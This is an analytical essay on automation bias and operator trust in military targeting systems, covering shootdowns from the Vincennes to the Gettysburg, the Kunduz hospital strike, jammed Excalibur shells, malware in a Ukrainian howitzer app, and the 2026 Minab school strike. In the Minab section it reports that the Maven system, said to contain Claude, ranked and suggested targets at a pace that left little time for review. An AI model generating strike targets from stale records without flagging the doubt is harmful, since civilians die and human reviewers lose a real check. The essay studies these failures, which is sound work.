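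The wrong altitude came in the last half-minute, when the captain, William Rogers, asked about the contact by its track number, 4474. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which Cox says was true of a different aircraft. The computer had merged the ship's track of the airliner with one from a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, and kept the frigate's number, 4131. It had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. As with the satellite receiver in Afghanistan, the data was correct but did not describe what the user thought it did.

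The Navy's own inquiry was less certain. In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that investigators could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the recorded data. One officer reported the descent more than once, and three others in the control room agreed, though perhaps not independently. A swapped track number explains one wrong answer more easily than it explains why four people believed the aircraft was descending.

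Rogers had less than five minutes to act after learning of the contact, and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his decision to fire. The climb was also hard to see. By Crowe's figures, the plane was at about 11,000 feet when it was around 15 miles away and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. At 360 knots, it was climbing roughly 2,000 feet a minute, so two readings ten seconds apart would have differed by only about 300 feet. Crowe suggested adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the ship's large screens.

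Crowe nevertheless doubted that these errors changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the contact would still have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile". It was heading for the ship from a military airfield, ignoring radio warnings, during a gunfight. He concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably.

The best evidence against him comes from David Carlson, captain of the Sides, who had heard the same F-14 identification. Carlson aimed his missile radar at the aircraft and saw no reaction, though a fighter pilot would probably have reacted. He also detected no fighter radar and saw the aircraft climb gradually, so he judged it an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than his.

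### How much automation bias explains

Automation bias can explain an error only where the operators had other evidence to weigh. One way to test it against other explanations is to ask what might have saved each aircraft. The table's Tornado entries follow the RAF Board, and the others are inferences from the accounts above.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew more sceptical of the software | Probably, if it had led them to wait | Possibly, if someone had queried the track | No, its data were right |
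| Narrower rules for classifying missiles | Probably | Unclear, as the track may have been false | No |
| A correct IFF reply, matched to the right aircraft | Yes | Unclear, for the same reason | Possibly, by preventing the F-14 label |
| A display showing the system's mode or the target's climb | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Better links to other units | Probably | No, if they carried the same false track | Possibly, if Carlson had spoken |

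The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence that their screen was wrong. They made the one check available to them, and it agreed with the screen. Their training to fire early does count as over-trust, but the Army had already written that over-trust into its doctrine, so it is a mistake to blame a bias in the operators. The classification rules and the missing signals explain the shootdown better, and because the crew was isolated, one broken transponder was enough to mislead them.

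The F/A-18 shootdown is a better example of over-reliance. People at three sites accepted a track that someone could have questioned, and each acceptance made the next easier. Even so, the last step was a *mode error*, in which an operator gives a sensible command while mistaken about the machine's state. A tactical director who completely distrusted the track could have given the same order, to be ready while he checked. The commanders had added a human decision to the sequence, but the wording of a routine order could trigger a launch.

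The Vincennes crew's expectation of an attack explains their error better than over-reliance on Aegis, which showed the airliner climbing. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already under attack. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, cited stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The gun had jammed, and a hard turn had sent loose objects flying across the control room.

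Display design made the misreading easier. The track number changed without the captain noticing, and the IFF window stayed on the airport after the aircraft had left. Ding attributes both the Vincennes shootdown and the 2003 shootdowns to how the military bought its software. The closest thing to automation bias that day happened on the Sides, where Carlson kept a correct judgement to himself because the Vincennes had a better computer.

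### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile usually arrives too quickly for anyone to ask, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, though no more missiles came. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

The Army also changed its training. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach them to query the system about why it has classified a track as it has. Commanders accept that the system can be wrong. But Hawley found that courses had not become much longer, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. He also reported that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the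 script. He gave no rates, so it is unclear whether the mistakes became rarer after the new training.

Combat is not much of a test either, since even a spotless record since 2003 would be weak evidence of the crews' judgement while the Air Force was deciding when they could fire. In 2005 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, recognised that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulated attacks with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 does not belong in Patriot's record, although the US military first blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspect a Kuwaiti fighter.

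A more recent Aegis case occurred on 22 December 2024, during attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One crew ejected before the missile hit their jet. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

The Gettysburg's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and so had Link 16, the network through which US ships and aircraft share their positions. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the operators on duty did not know the IFF was down. The investigation, quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the crew acted on "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. They also thought that every friendly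 aircraft had already landed.

This looks more like automation bias than anything on the Vincennes, because the crew treated the lack of a friendly signal as evidence about the aircraft when a fault had caused it. One of the aircrews radioed "Stop shooting at us", yet the officer running the strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, which left the two ships' crews little time to learn how their systems worked together or to practise contradicting each other.

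The investigators judged the captain more harshly than earlier investigators had judged Rogers. They blamed both the equipment and the crew, but held that he could have understood the faults and allowed for them, and the Navy removed him from command. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software and begun 15 training initiatives. It also found that the IFF problem affected other ships. Because the Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions, it is hard to tell whether any of the initiatives teaches crews to notice that an identification system has stopped working.

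## When operators doubt the system: Kunduz, workarounds and abandoned tools

On the night of 2–3 October 2015, the crew of a US gunship over Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, had the correct coordinates for their target. When they first pointed a camera at those coordinates, they saw an empty field, so they turned to a spoken description instead. The targeting system showed them the right building before they fired, but they fired 211 shells into a hospital about 400 m from the target.

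The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, also known as Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital as a trauma centre. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) is the fullest record of the strike and includes long extracts from the crew's recorded conversations. The military blacked out many passages, including most of the technical ones.

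### A correct grid and an empty field

The Taliban had captured Kunduz on 28 September. US Special Forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in and held the police headquarters. On the night of the strike, Afghan special forces planned to seize a building 506 m from the headquarters that belonged to the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence service. The Americans believed the Taliban controlled the building.

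The gunship was an AC-130U, a transport aircraft converted to carry guns that fire from its side as it circles. It took off 69 minutes early because the ground force needed help, so the crew left without a briefing or a chart of protected sites. The hospital had been on the US no-strike list for almost a year. Headquarters emailed the missing information, but the aircraft's data link failed on the way, and nobody checked that the email had arrived.

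Near Kunduz, the crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved away. They were more than eight miles from the target when they received its coordinates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report on Afghan hospital attack ‘shocking,’ medical group says*. An air controller with the ground force read out the grid reference of the NDS building, and the navigator read it back correctly. The television camera operator pointed the camera at the grid reference and saw a field 329 m west of the building.

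Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There’s More To The Story* reported that General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, blamed the angle from which the crew were viewing the city. To illustrate the effect with an invented altitude and pointing error, suppose that an aircraft is 3 km above the ground and 13 km away, and that its camera points a third of a degree too high. The line of sight meets the ground at such a shallow angle that the point in the picture moves by about 350 m. From 3 km away, the same error moves it by only about 35 m. The same small fault could therefore spoil a reading from the distant orbit but hardly matter from an orbit over the city.

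The crew's first doubt was therefore reasonable, because a field was obviously not the target and the system was less accurate at that distance. The camera operator searched nearby and found a large walled compound, which was the hospital. "Unless the grids are off," he said, "this is the only large complex in the area." The fire control officer, who managed the gun computer's target data, then replaced the target's position with the compound's, "since that's most likely what it is". This turned a temporary error into a lasting one, because the computer now held an accurate position for the wrong building.

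The false starting point also made the hospital easier to find than the target. The crew estimated that the hospital compound was 300 m from the field, slightly closer than the NDS building, so anyone searching outwards from the field for a large compound could easily have reached the hospital first.

The navigator told the ground controller that the grid led to a field, described the complex 300 m to the southwest and asked if it was the target. About 15 seconds later the controller said that it was, but neither he nor his commander could see either building. The commander was relying on Afghan officers who spoke through an interpreter, and the ground team couldn't receive the aircraft's video because they were short of batteries. The crew didn't know any of this. The controller had referred to the compound "that your sensor is on right now", which made it sound as though he could see the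 video.

### The second look

The gunship later moved to an orbit over the city, where its sensors were more accurate. The camera operator entered the original grid again, and this time the camera pointed to the NDS building. He told the crew that the building looked like a prison and that he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and the pilot, who was on the same channel, said nothing.

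The controller said that he had "great confidence in the grids passed". The navigator replied that the grid had sent the crew to an open field, but he never told the ground force that a second reading of the same grid had led to a different compound. Telling them could have exposed the error, because they would have learned that the crew were considering two buildings and that the grid pointed to the other one.

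The navigator asked for a better description of the target. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched main gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered vehicle gate on the north, while the only vehicle gate the crew saw at the NDS building was on the south. The crew discussed whether the covered gate counted as arched, then settled on the hospital. One crew member later wrote that they "knew with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the right compound.

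The gate was real evidence, so the crew had two conflicting clues. Some invented numbers can show how much weight each deserved. Suppose the crew had thought the grid equally likely to be right or wrong. A correct grid would put the camera on a large walled compound nearly every time, while a wrong one might do so by luck one time in 20. Seeing the NDS building at the grid should then have raised the odds that the grid was right to 20 to 1. If the ground force got the side of the gate right four times in five, the gate should have cut those odds to 5 to 1, leaving a one-in-six chance that the hospital was the target. The NDS building was still the more likely target, but there was too much doubt to justify firing at either.

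The gunship crew at Kunduz had time to resolve the discrepancy. They watched the hospital for 68 minutes before they fired, and investigators found that the target was not urgent and that the aircraft had recently refuelled. By comparison, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about one minute. The gunship crew could have read out the grid of the compound they were watching and asked the controller to compare it with his own. Even a rough comparison would have shown that the two positions were more than 400 m apart.

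Before firing, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the target was "the large t-shape building" in the centre of the compound. The controller, who had never seen the building, said yes. Investigators criticised both men for non-standard language and described the navigator's wording as leading.

The recordings of the Kunduz aircrew show a narrower doubt than Sisk's *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'*, which describes a crew who did not believe this was the right building and repeatedly asked for confirmation. In the recordings, several of the crew were unsure what the ground commander wanted when the controller asked them to "soften the target", and the camera operator called him "very vague". But only the camera operator seems to have recognised that they might be watching the wrong compound. Investigators concluded that the navigator had "ignored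 an accurate target grid location in favor of a vaguely described compound".

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that the crew "remained fixated on the physical description" (Hlad 2015, *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*). In laboratory experiments on trust, people stayed suspicious of an aid that failed early, which suggests why the crew may have done this. The gunship's system failed on its first attempt and then succeeded once. The experiments cannot prove what happened in the aircraft, and inexperience may explain as much, since the crew had flown only one combat mission together and the controller had never directed one.

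The crew stopped trusting the grid but still trusted the person on the radio, who could not see the target. The ground force trusted that the crew was looking where the grid pointed. Each side took the other's confidence as confirmation, much as the Patriot operators did when two radars showed the same false missile.

### The deaths and the objections to the official account

At 2.07 a.m., one minute before the gunship opened fire, a crew member radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody acknowledged them or compared them with the no-strike list. MSF phoned at 2.19 to say that its hospital was under attack. Headquarters then obtained the target's coordinates from the crew, but asked whether their fire was affecting the trauma centre "to the south", as though it were a separate building. A crew member replied that all the effects were around the T-shaped building. The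 gunship kept firing until 2.38, when the ground commander ordered a ceasefire.

Investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the death toll to 42, including 14 of its staff. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* gives the higher figure but notes that the US government relied mainly on MSF's casualty estimates and had not independently verified them. The two sides disagree about how long the attack lasted, which MSF's inquiry put at about an hour.

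CENTCOM (2016) attributed the strike to fatigue and "a combination of human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures". It identified 16 service members for possible discipline. Their commanders removed some from their posts and gave others reprimands or retraining, but nobody faced criminal charges. Campbell concluded that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. CENTCOM did not call this a war crime because, it said, the term is usually reserved for intentional acts.

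MSF (2016) rejected that reasoning. Meinie Nicolai, president of its Belgian section, said that intent did not decide whether an attack was a grave breach of humanitarian law, and that it was "incomprehensible" that nobody had called the strike off. MSF considered the penalties out of proportion to the harm and objected that victims' families could neither sue the US military nor claim compensation. CENTCOM had announced condolence payments to more than 170 people and families, but these are not the same as a legal claim. MSF also did not accept a military inquiry as final and asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a body set up under the Geneva Conventions, to investigate. In April 2016, MSF was still waiting for an answer.

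Unlike the disagreement about law, another of MSF's complaints does depend on the software. In November 2015, MSF said people had died simply because its hospital was "the closest large building to an open field" and roughly matched a description. The recordings largely support this account of the crew's first choice, but "simply" leaves out that the crew later saw the correct building and rejected it because of the gate. MSF also asked in 2016 what description the Afghans had originally given. The published report records what the controller passed on, but not the Afghans' own words, so an outsider cannot tell whether they put the gate on the wrong side or someone changed the detail in translation.

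The military's remedy was to load the no-strike list into aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on a radio link. This could have prevented the Kunduz strike if someone had checked the compound's position against the list. It would not have resolved the crew's doubt about which of two buildings was the target. Votel said he had no plans to stop strikes on targets that the controller cannot see.

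### Living with a faulty system

The system had given the fire control officer a useless answer, so he replaced the target's position by hand and carried on. Computer users do this every day and call it a *workaround*. It differs from disuse because the operator keeps the tool and replaces only the step that doesn't work.

US howitzer crews have long used workarounds with AFATDS, which Army Times calls error-prone. The 4th Infantry Division tried its intended successor in September 2025. With the new software, the gun was ready to fire before the crew had finished digging in the two spades that hold it in place. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told Army Times that the artillery operators would call it "a life changing event". Their enthusiasm shows how slow and frustrating they found the old program, but not whether either program was more accurate. A faster program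 can also contain bad coordinates.

The article gives no list of the crews' workarounds, and many are probably harmless, such as restarting a frozen computer. The risk comes when a workaround removes a check or adds a manual step. For example, a crew may retype a target's position because a digital message has failed to arrive. Suppose they mistype one digit in 1,000. A ten-digit grid reference then contains an error about 1% of the time. The reference consists of two five-digit numbers, one for the distance east and one for the distance north, so the size of the error depends on which digit is wrong:

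| Wrong digit in either number | Size of the error | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| First or second | 1 km to 90 km | Often obvious on a map |
| Third | 100 m to 900 m | Easy to miss, and large enough to hit the wrong place |
| Fourth | 10 m to 90 m | Easy to miss, with effects that depend on the weapon |
| Fifth | 1 m to 9 m | Usually unimportant |

If every digit is equally likely to be wrong, a fifth of the errors fall into the dangerous middle range, so about one retyped mission in 500 has such an error. A crew could use the workaround for months, see it succeed nearly every time and reasonably conclude that it was safe.

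Operators who are used to troubleshooting are also less alarmed by unfamiliar faults, and treat a strange reading as another thing to get past. The gunship crew treated the empty field this way, but investigators could see that it was a warning about the aircraft's position, which affected every grid the crew entered from that orbit.

Commanders can create workarounds too. After the Tornado shootdown, they put Patriot's launchers on standby, a sensible response to a system they no longer fully trusted. The workaround failed because it depended on everyone remembering that the software was still set to fire.

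A better response to a recurring fault is to report it and get it repaired. Ellis's soldiers could do this with the new software because they met developers between exercises to describe faults, and they received fixes within days or weeks. A crew using a long-established program has less reason to report a fault if nothing changed the last time. Its workaround then becomes the only repair, and the people responsible for the software may never learn of the problem.

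### Excalibur under Russian jamming

Ukrainian soldiers gave up with good reason on Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell that uses satellite signals to steer itself to a set of coordinates. In early use it let a gun hit a small target with one or two rounds, but Russian forces then learned to jam the signals. This fault differs from a bad grid reference because the coordinates can be correct while the shell loses track of its own position in flight.

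In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a US congressional subcommittee that about 70% of Excalibur shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later. In May 2024 The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the rate fell below 10% over a period of months, and reported that Ukraine's military had stopped using the shells in 2023.

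The two accounts agree closely on how far the hit rate fell, but less closely on how fast. Neither included the firing records, so it is unclear how many shells the figures cover, how near a shell had to land to count as a hit, or how much the rate varied along the front. Jamming is local, so a shell might have worked in one sector and failed in the next. Still, a drop from about 70% to below 10% is too large for these uncertainties to explain entirely.

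At a 70% hit rate, a gun needs an average of 1.4 shells for each hit. At 10% it needs 10, and at 6% nearly 17. Each extra shell costs money and keeps the gun in place longer, where enemy artillery may find it. A guided shell also costs far more than an ordinary one, so it becomes a worse choice than ordinary shells with a drone observer correcting the aim well before its hit rate reaches zero.

Crews could discover this quickly if they saw where their shells landed, and Ukrainian units often had a drone overhead. If a shell still hits 70% of the time, the chance of three misses in a row is only 2.7%, so after three misses a crew has good reason to suspect that something has changed. Crews can't discover rare faults, such as a wrong datum or a mistyped grid, as quickly.

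Abandoning the shell solved the immediate problem but created a smaller one, because crews who stop firing a weapon also stop collecting evidence about it. If the manufacturer improves the receiver or the enemy moves the jammer, the unit's opinion will still be based on its last bad month with the shell. The 2023 figures are therefore weak evidence about a newer shell, or about a different part of the front in late 2026.

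A unit that has stopped using a shell could test it occasionally to decide whether to resume. Suppose it fires ten shells and resumes use if at least three hit. The shells would pass only about 2% of the time if their true hit rate is still 6%, and more than 99% of the time if it has returned to 70%. Ten expensive shells are a lot for an army short of ammunition to use on a test, but one unit could run it for many others if it shares the result and the local jamming conditions.

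Crews were justified in giving up on Excalibur in 2023 because the shell had become worse and they had another way to hit the target. Refusing it during its first successful weeks would have been disuse. Over Kunduz, the gunship crew went from justified distrust to disuse within an hour. They had good reason to set aside the grid while it pointed to a field, but after the aircraft moved and the camera pointed to the NDS building, they were rejecting the better evidence.

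### The Ukrainian howitzer app

Soldiers can also have reason to doubt software whose calculations are right. In 2013, a Ukrainian artillery officer wrote a phone app to speed up aiming calculations for the D-30, a Soviet-designed 122 mm howitzer. About 9,000 artillery personnel used it, according to CCDCOE's *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. By the end of 2014, Ukrainian military forums had links to a second version containing X-Agent, a spying program that could collect a phone's location, messages and contacts.

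CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, announced the discovery in December 2016. It attributed the altered app to the hacking group Fancy Bear, or APT28, which it linked to Russian military intelligence. It also suggested that the malware had helped Russian-backed forces find and destroy Ukrainian guns. As evidence, it claimed that Ukraine had lost more than 80% of its D-30s in two years of war, compared with about half of its artillery overall.

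That comparison proved unreliable, and in March 2017 CrowdStrike cut its estimate of D-30 losses to between 15% and 20%. Ukraine's defence ministry had denied the claimed losses that January and said the app had nothing to do with the guns it had lost. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, the London research body whose equipment counts CrowdStrike had used, also said the company had misused its data.

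The revised figure removes the statistical argument. If the malware had been exposing D-30 crews, D-30 losses should have been unusually high. CCDCOE gives losses of about 20% for the D-30 and about 50% for all artillery, which would make the D-30 one of the safer guns to operate. That comparison is also doubtful, because the 50% figure comes from a 2016 article that predates the revision, and the two figures may not have been counted in the same way.

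The company may have found real malware in the altered app and still been wrong about its effect on the battlefield. CCDCOE judges that the app probably could not provide all the information an attacker needed, and notes that Russian-backed units still used drones to find the guns' exact positions. It also says the stolen data may have made attacks more frequent and more precise. Losses alone could hardly show how much the app mattered, because D-30 units may have differed from others in where they fought and how often they fired.

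Howitzer crews needed to know which copy of the program they had, but they could not find out from the accuracy of their fire, because the original and the altered version could give identical firing data. New America, which credits Yaroslav Sherstyuk with an early ballistic calculator for artillery officers, reports that he took it off the public Android app store in 2014 and that the military then began to distribute it officially. A crew that got the program from the military had much less to fear than one that had followed a link on a forum.

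Deleting every copy of the app would have carried its own danger, because a crew that returns to tables and hand calculation takes longer to fire and stays longer in a position that the enemy may already have seen. It was sensible to doubt where a copy came from, but not the app itself. Crews who heard only that "the artillery app" had led to the loss of most of Ukraine's D-30s would have struggled to draw that distinction, so an exaggerated warning could have driven them away from a useful tool.

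### Why soldiers adopted volunteers' software

Ukrainian gunners kept using homemade software after the D-30 affair, partly because it saved time on calculations they already had to do. Sherstyuk's calculator, ArtOS, worked out firing data from the range and the weather. It became popular among artillery crews once he released a smartphone version, before the military distributed it. Crews therefore chose it themselves, and could compare its answers with those they had always worked out by hand.

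It also ran on equipment they owned or could buy. GIS Arta, which grew out of ArtOS, works on phones, laptops and tablets, and connects through military radios, mobile networks or Starlink satellite internet. Artillery units mark themselves as available, much as drivers do in a taxi app, and the program considers which weapon suits the target. It might send a mortar team against soldiers in the open and an artillery unit against a vehicle. Much of this is familiar to anyone who has used a commercial phone app.

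The need was also severe. New America reported in 2023 that Russian guns outnumbered Ukrainian ones by 20 to one on some parts of the front. An outnumbered battery gains more from faster targeting than a well-supplied one does, because it can fire and leave before the enemy fires back, and can combine guns in several places against the same target. The time saved matters even if the software is no more accurate than a careful officer with a slide rule.

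Kropyva benefited from similar conditions, but its exact appeal is harder to document. The reported number of installations may include tablets that soldiers have lost or no longer use. It also does not measure how often crews rely on the firing data rather than the shared map, or establish that the software is accurate.

Crews used the homemade programs in combat every day, an advantage AFATDS often lacked in the exercises its users complained about. A Ukrainian crew with a drone could watch the shell land and see whether the program's answer had been good. Crews could then drop a poor tool and recommend a good one to the next battery. This selection works well against faults that show up often, but less well against a wrong datum setting that matters only when a target comes from another unit, or against spyware that doesn't affect the shooting.

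Like the Ukrainians, Russian soldiers took up ordinary devices that did a job they needed done, and accepted whatever risks came with the software. According to Ukrainian sources cited by New America, Russian commanders around Bakhmut used a commercial navigation app, Alpine Quest, to locate Ukrainian equipment and plan attack routes. Russian troops also spread several smartphones across the field to record the sound of guns, and a central tablet calculated where the shots had come from.

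## Minab and AI-assisted target lists: accurate coordinates from outdated records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, unlike at Kunduz, where the gunship crew had the right coordinates but fired at another building. The planners' record of what the Minab building was, however, was years out of date.

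A target record contains a location and a description. An analyst with good imagery can measure a building's location to within a few metres, and that location stays the same. The building's use can change within weeks, which makes the description outdated. The datum, format and height in the Minab record could all have been right. Better missile guidance would not have helped, and an observer watching the missiles land would have reported direct hits.

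### The old label and the 2019 note

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). According to the online journal Just Security, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building a legitimate target because of that earlier use. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced the school off from the base, painted it in bright colours and added playgrounds.

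In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal inquiry, citing anonymous officials. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises that account, reports that an American intelligence analyst identified some of the changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database that planners used. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, gives the same explanation. The US military therefore had a warning about the site for almost seven years.

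The analyst's note was an independent check because it came from looking at the site itself instead of the old entry. The check failed because nobody transferred the note from one system to the other.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report from July, in which three sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. If that is right, a missing link between two databases explains only part of the failure, because a commander who knows that many records are old can order a new check of the list without having read the note about Minab.

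The UN investigators described a different piece of faulty intelligence. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports their conclusion that the United States had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not verified it adequately. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg attributed the error to the old label. Both accounts could be true. Planners may have wanted to hit the compound because of the reported commander, and counted the school as part of it because of the old label.

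### The strike and the dead

The investigators belonged to a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to examine Iran's crackdown on protesters. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an article from the advocacy outlet YAC News that quotes the mission's report, puts the attack between 10.30 and 11.30 am, during the school week. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. It concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or blast damage from the base.

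Two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor, and the children moved upstairs. The second struck the upper floor and killed many of them. A widely scattered salvo might have missed the school or hit it only once.

There is no final count of the dead. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, counted 156: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, although these categories add up to 155. It also cites independent investigators who counted 157, including 123 children, 15 of them six years old.

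Other totals are higher. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gave more than 170 in May. Later accounts are mostly closer to the lower figures. The UN mission put the dead at more than 150, including about 120 children, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gave 156 dead, including 120 children, in late November. Most of these numbers come from Iranian officials, but the independent count differs from the prosecutor's by only one death and three children.

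### More than 1,000 targets in a few days

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by O'Connor's account, 13,000 in the first month. Officials told Bloomberg that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the attack, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

The Maven Smart System made that pace possible because it lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging. In earlier wars, staff could take hours to prepare a proposed target list, which includes checking that each target fits the aims of the operation. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's report, says that Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes.

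Commanders had an order for an overwhelming first blow, and they used the time they saved to add targets instead of checking the records. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, which leaves operators an "exceedingly small" window for review.

Civilian-harm mitigation teams map where civilians live and work near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Bloomberg reported that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team from ten people to one. The team had not looked at the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

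A rough calculation indicates the effect of the cut. Suppose the planners had three days and each team member worked 16 hours a day. One person would have had 48 hours for 1,000 targets, or just under three minutes each. Ten people would have had almost half an hour per target, long enough to open a recent satellite image and search for a school's name on a public map. One person could still have usefully checked the oldest records first, if the database made them easy to find.

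### Reviews that shared one assumption

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match weapons to targets), legal advisers and commanders all had a part in reviewing the Minab target before the missiles were launched. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout.

Extra reviewers are much less useful when they all start from the same record. If five reviewers each had an independent, even chance of spotting a wrong classification, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if four out of five wrong classifications looked sound to anyone working from the database, at least 80% of the errors would get through, however many reviewers used it.

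The legal review also depended on the record. A legal adviser weighs the military value of a target against the likely harm to civilians. If a building was listed as an IRGC facility, the adviser would assign it a high value and expect no children there, and so could apply the law correctly and still approve the strike.

The imagery specialists had the best chance of catching the error because they were looking at images of the site. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that specialists can find changes by comparing satellite images in fine detail, but that it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. The article adds that without one, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

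That is a little too generous to the reviewers, because the playground and sports markings were visible in single images and public information showed that there was a school. But soldiers play sport too, and someone who already believes that a compound is military can mistake a painted court for part of a barracks. The Canadian reservists who read a warning of a threat saw more enemies in a simulated village, and an "IRGC" label may have had a similar effect on people reading a satellite image.

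### What Maven did, as far as anyone has reported

Press accounts differ on how much Maven contributed to this strike. According to Klare, senior officials said that in the campaign as a whole, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder adds that Maven contained Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, and that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the campaign's first day.

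The evidence suggests that the chatbot was not to blame for the strike on the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a model like Claude apparently played no decisive role, and attributes the strike to outdated data. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, cites New York Times reporting that the military did not necessarily use Maven's Claude component for this attack.

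EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) goes further in the other direction, saying Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site. Fuller summaries of Bloomberg's report support a weaker claim, that the site entered the process with its existing IRGC classification and Maven helped combine the intelligence and rank the targets. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That was his opinion, but Central Command has also said that humans decide what to attack and when.

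Even if a person made the final decision, Maven could have mattered a lot or a little. If it proposed the school, it drew attention to a forgotten entry that people might never have looked at otherwise. If planners had already chosen the compound, Maven mostly made the process faster. Only the military's own records could show which happened.

### Palantir, the analysts and the officials

According to Bloomberg's sources in the inquiry, some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software to be "at fault". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports both positions.

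Palantir's first point describes a division of labour. If the company never undertook to check the intelligence, the staff trusted Maven to do something outside its purpose, much as the controller in Afghanistan in 2001 trusted a navigation receiver to hold a target's position. Staff could see that Maven was good at assembling information quickly, and they may have assumed that a program with so much data would detect a contradiction. They then took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which is the second form of automation bias.

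The second point depends on what "at fault" means. Software can work as its makers intended and still help to cause an accident. A screen that presents a ten-year-old classification in the same way as one from last week makes the old one easier to believe. It remains unclear whether Maven showed reviewers the age of the Minab classification, and what reviewers learned in training about the program's limits. Without those facts, it is hard to say whether they were careless or had a reasonable but mistaken idea of the program.

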